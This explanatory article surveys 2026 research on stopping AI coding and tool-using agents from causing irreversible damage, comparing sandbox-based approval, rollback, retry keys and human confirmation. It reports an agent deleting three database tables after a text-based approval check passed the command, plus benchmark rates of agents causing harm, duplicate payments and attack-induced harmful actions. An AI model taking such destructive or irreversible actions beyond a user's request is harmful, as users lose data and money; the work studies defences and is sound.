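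*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in a test project where the coding agent Claude Code deleted three database tables while following a user's request. The user asked it to run a database migration with the command `make migrate`, but the project's script for that command also deletes the tables. Claude Code's automatic approval system, which judges commands from their text, allowed the command, and the agent ran it.

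Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the working environment with no network access. It records what changed and sends a short report to a separate model, which checks whether the changes fit the user's request. If they don't, Caper restores the state from before the command and sends the agent the reason. In the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part of the script.

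They compared approval methods on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark and on 102 tasks in which a project's own tools secretly delete or overwrite a file. The middle three systems ran inside Claude Code, and the others ran in a simpler setup.

| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Hidden-damage tasks completed safely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
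| Claude Code's text-based approval | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Agent reviews and undoes changes afterwards | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Judging the text of commands more strictly would not have solved the problem. Without a report of the commands' effects, Caper's approving model blocked 62% of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 1% when it had the report.

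Undoing changes works only if the agent notices the damage. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those runs ended in harm. Undoing changes also can't take back a password the agent has already sent to someone. Wu and colleagues give this as the explanation for the 21.2% on SABER.

Rolling back local changes is technically easy. The system in *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's changes in a staging area before committing them, and it can discard them in a median of 4 milliseconds. But neither a sandbox nor a staging area can take back a message that has left the machine. Caper cuts off the network for this reason. A deployed agent that has to send messages or payments can't do that, so it needs some other protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, finds that rollback is the rarest capability and that rollback of external effects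 is even rarer.

Trying again can also cause irreversible damage. Suppose an agent charges a customer, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent repeats the request, the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this fault with two small models on 12 business tasks. Without the fault, the agents succeeded in 83.5% of trials. With it, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying produced duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

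One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request, so that the server recognises a repeat and doesn't carry it out again. This raised success from 40% to 100% for a subscription renewal and from 65% to 100% for a wire transfer. However, only three of the 12 services supported such keys, and the agent couldn't add that support itself, so whether it could safely retry a payment depended on the server.

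A person could also confirm dangerous actions, but many tools don't require this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examines tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It estimates that 90% of the tools capable of irreversible changes have no server-side confirmation, with a 95% interval of 82% to 95%. The program that runs the agent may require confirmation instead, but people tire of frequent requests. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Many of those requests are surely for harmless commands, so users have to spot the rare dangerous one.

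Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions by whether someone can reverse them and use this to decide which need approval. They applied their rules to recorded runs, including 29 in which an attack had led to an identifiable harmful action. The rules would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The rules added nine approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs. With only 29 attack cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

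A tool's name is not enough to determine whether an action is recoverable. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on whether the system had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. Deleting a file an hour after the last backup loses an hour's work, but the same command in a folder that nobody backed up can lose everything in it.
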